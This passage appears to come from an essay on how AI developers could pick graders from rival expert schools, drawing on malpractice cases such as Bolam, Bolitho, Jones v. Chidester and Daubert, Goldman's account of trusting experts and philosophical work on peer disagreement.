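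For some medical decisions, such as choosing a drug when patients' survival is on record, outcome training avoids having to choose between schools. Even then, patients need reasons in order to consent. In law and history, the reasons are much of the product. The losing side in a case needs an opinion it can appeal, and readers of a history of Battalion 101 need more than the conclusion "peer pressure". A legal model trained only on verdicts could predict the court's decision correctly but attach reasons that no school would accept, just as Uesato and colleagues' answer-trained models sometimes reached correct answers through faulty steps.

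### How courts admit rival methods

Judges in malpractice cases regularly face two groups of doctors, one defending a treatment and the other condemning it. The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam fractured both hip sockets during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital gave without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether relaxants were worth their risks. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts the practice as proper, even if others reject it. The jury found for the hospital.

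In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, added the condition that a body of opinion must withstand logical analysis, which includes having weighed the risks against the benefits. A two-year-old boy had suffered brain damage after his breathing failed in hospital, and experts disagreed about whether a doctor should have put a tube into his airway. The court accepted the defence experts' view as logical and expected that judges would rarely reject competent experts' opinions for failing this test.

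Pennsylvania's courts also consider how many experts support a school. Billy Jones had leg surgery in 1979, and the surgeon, John Chidester, used a tourniquet to keep blood away from the area. Jones was left with nerve damage, and experts at the trial disagreed about the technique. The jury heard that the doctor was not liable if a "reputable and respected" body of experts supported him, and it found in his favor. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial. In *Jones v. Chidester*, Justice Papadakos (1992) wrote that a school of thought needs "a considerable number of recognized and respected professionals". They don't have to be a majority, but a small minority is not enough. The court set no figure and required the doctor to prove that the school exists.

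The judges in *Jones* also disagreed about who should decide whether there are two schools. The majority left it to the jury, while Justice Zappala thought the judge should rule on it. Six years later, in *Gala v. Hamilton*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a doctor can establish the second school through expert testimony, without showing that it appears in the medical literature, according to Lexplug's summary of the case. Other American courts use different tests. *Panacea or Pandora's Box*, an article on *Jones*, distinguishes three: whether a considerable number of doctors support the treatment, whether a respectable minority does, or whether a reasonable and prudent doctor would use it.

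American federal courts apply a different test to decide whether a jury may hear an expert. From 1923, many courts required general acceptance of the expert's method in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court replaced this with several factors, none decisive alone: whether the method can be and has been tested, peer review, the error rate, and general acceptance. Two families had claimed that a morning sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of earlier data, although published studies of human patients had found no link. An appeals court later excluded that testimony. Pennsylvania's evidence rule rejects the *Daubert* test, according to the Pennsylvania Code.

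### Using the legal tests to choose graders

A developer could apply any of these tests to a school before hiring graders from it. The likely results are:

| | Doctors who trust mechanism | Homeopaths | Textualists and purposivists | Holocaust deniers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***Bolam*** | Admit | Depends on the field | Admit both | Exclude |
| ***Bolitho*** | Admit if they weigh the risks | Exclude | Admit both | Exclude |
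| ***Jones*** | Admit | Depends on the field | Admit both | Exclude |
| ***Daubert*** | Depends on the claim | Exclude | Unclear | Exclude |

Homeopathy shows the weakness of relying on professional opinion. Few respected doctors will support homeopaths, but nearly all homeopaths will, so the result depends on whether the field is defined as medicine or homeopathy. *Bolitho* is more useful here because a logical account of homeopathy's benefits would have to explain how its remedies work when many are so dilute that they probably contain none of the original substance. Trials could exclude homeopathy under *Daubert* without settling how the remedies might work.

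The *Daubert* standard fits law poorly because it considers a method's known error rate, and nobody knows the error rate of textualism. A developer who applied it strictly might exclude every legal school, while one who applied it leniently would rely on general acceptance and admit both main schools.

Holocaust deniers fail all four tests, and a London trial shows how to exclude them without just voting on their conclusion. In 2000 the writer David Irving lost a libel case against the historian Deborah Lipstadt, who had called him a denier. The historian Richard Evans had checked Irving's claims against the documents he cited, and the judge found that Irving had deliberately misrepresented the evidence. Browning and Goldhagen disagree about how far to trust a policeman's testimony, but either could have checked Irving's claims as Evans did.

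The tests that depend on professional support also protect established mistakes. Before CAST, a considerable number of respected cardiologists prescribed drugs to suppress extra beats, so the *Jones* test would have admitted them as graders. The same test could exclude a new school with a better method but few members.

Malpractice law is also difficult to borrow from because it decides whether a doctor should pay damages. A court can tolerate a method that few people would want to teach, because rejecting it would punish a doctor for a reasonable choice. But training a model on a school's grades spreads that school's method to everyone who uses the model. This is a reason to hold schools to a stricter standard than *Bolam*, and *Bolitho*'s requirement of a defensible argument is probably the best starting point of the four.

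### Trusting experts as an outsider

Most developers are neither judges nor doctors, so they face what Goldman calls the novice's problem of choosing between two experts without sharing their expertise. Goldman lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- assessments by third parties, including formal qualifications
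- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Even a developer who can't follow the arguments can notice that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman considers this some evidence of expertise, though a skilled debater can fake it. Interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of company-funded ones. The conference before CAST shows why a developer should ask graders who pays them. Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence, but they are the hardest to obtain in law and history.

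The second source, agreement, often counts for less than it seems to. Suppose experts X and Y both accept a claim H. By Bayes' rule, their agreement multiplies the odds that H is true by

When schools X and Y both accept a claim H, the likelihood ratio for H is the product of two ratios: P(X accepts | H) / P(X accepts | not H) × P(Y accepts | X accepts, H) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, not H). The first ratio measures how strongly X's acceptance supports H, and the second measures how much Y's acceptance adds once X's is known.

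If expert Y agrees with expert X whether or not claim H is true, Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. For example, if each expert accepts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones (the figures are invented), one expert's acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.7/0.3 = 2.3. Acceptance by three independent experts multiplies the odds by 12.7. Thirty pupils who always repeat their teacher's judgment still multiply them by only 2.3, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of the three independent experts.

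This matters for any rule that counts supporters, including the one in *Jones*. If most young lawyers learned their method from the same model, their support would be little evidence that the method is good. A developer should therefore record where graders trained and which models they use. Goldman still gives numbers some weight, because scientists who criticise one another's work are partly independent, and a second expert who has looked for flaws in the first one's argument adds support.

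Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general. It could fail, for example, if the pupils chose their teacher well. If thirty capable people examined several teachers and picked the same one, their choice is evidence about that teacher, even if they now repeat whatever the teacher says.

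Goldman's account also defines expertise by true beliefs. This works well for the claim that a drug prevents deaths, but is much less useful for the claim that judges should ignore a law's purpose, unless there is a fact of the matter about how judges should interpret laws.

### When equals disagree

Philosophers debate what an expert should do when an equally reliable colleague disagrees. Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* describes two copy-editors with equally good records who check the same article. One finds 76 mistakes and the other finds 70. On the conciliatory view, each should become much less confident in their own count, because neither has an independent reason to think the other made the error. On the steadfast view, an expert may keep a belief that the evidence supports, even if an equal disagrees.

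The conciliatory view seems to have trouble with deniers. The philosopher Thomas Kelly imagines someone who learns that an otherwise sensible acquaintance denies the Holocaust. The view appears to require this person to become less confident that the Holocaust happened, since it forbids dismissing the acquaintance simply because it did. The philosopher David Christensen replies that such an extreme disagreement is very unlikely to come from an honest slip. The acquaintance is more likely to be joking, lying or badly confused, and one can discount the opinion for that reason. Kelly finds this reply artificial. Justin would instead narrow the rule, so that people set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement puts in doubt.

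For a developer, the rule against begging the question is useful even if the conciliatory view is wrong. A textualist who excludes purposivists because they reach non-textualist results is using the disputed method to judge its rival. The Irving case avoided this problem because misquoting a document is a fault by every school's standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists other things to compare, such as ability, background knowledge, the evidence considered, time spent and bias. Textualist and purposivist judges look roughly equal on these, but homeopaths who ignore the trials have considered less of the evidence than their critics.

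The conciliatory view would then suggest giving equal schools equal weight, but, like Stein's argument about dissents, it applies only if the schools are answering the same question. Justin limits the view to accuracy, because two people who start from different assumptions can both be rational and still disagree. The copy-editors' magazine has a strict style guide, so at most one editor is right. Textualists and purposivists are more like editors who disagree about which style guide to use.

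A developer also can't avoid the choice by suspending judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor whose colleagues find surgery and medication equally promising. She can decline to believe that either is better, but if she delays, she has in effect chosen not to operate. Similarly, if the developer leaves every disputed answer out of training, the model keeps whatever default method it already had.

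### The case for choosing one school openly

Given these difficulties, a developer might do better to pick one respectable school and announce the choice. A model trained this way would treat similar cases alike and avoid the contradictions that can arise when a reward combines majority votes on separate steps. The developer would also be accountable for a decision that users can see and critics can examine. If a company announced that its legal model was textualist, a purposivist could show where textualism led to bad results, and a textualist could show where the model had failed to follow it. Neither could easily criticise a model trained on the averaged ratings of 200 graders whose views were unknown.

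*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for this. It argues that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people with a stake in it have negotiated and agreed on. Different systems can therefore follow different standards. On that view, a therapy chatbot could use cognitive behavioural therapy and a model for Connecticut's courts could follow the state's plain-meaning rule. The public would still have access to several schools even though each system followed only one.

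The argument for choosing one school and announcing the choice is convincing where a legislature has prescribed the method or users have asked for a particular kind of treatment. It is weaker for a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom will never read the announcement and had no say in the choice. Choosing one school also concentrates the risk of error. If every hospital's model had followed the majority of cardiologists before CAST showed that certain antiarrhythmic drugs increased deaths, fewer doctors would have doubted those drugs.

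Coherence doesn't require a single school either. A conditional reward can keep each answer within one method, as long as someone fixes the method before seeing the result. The developer can be just as accountable for a published list of schools, with the reasons for admitting each, and critics can attack the list as easily as a single choice. A developer who chose textualism would also still have to choose between Gorsuch's version and Kavanaugh's.
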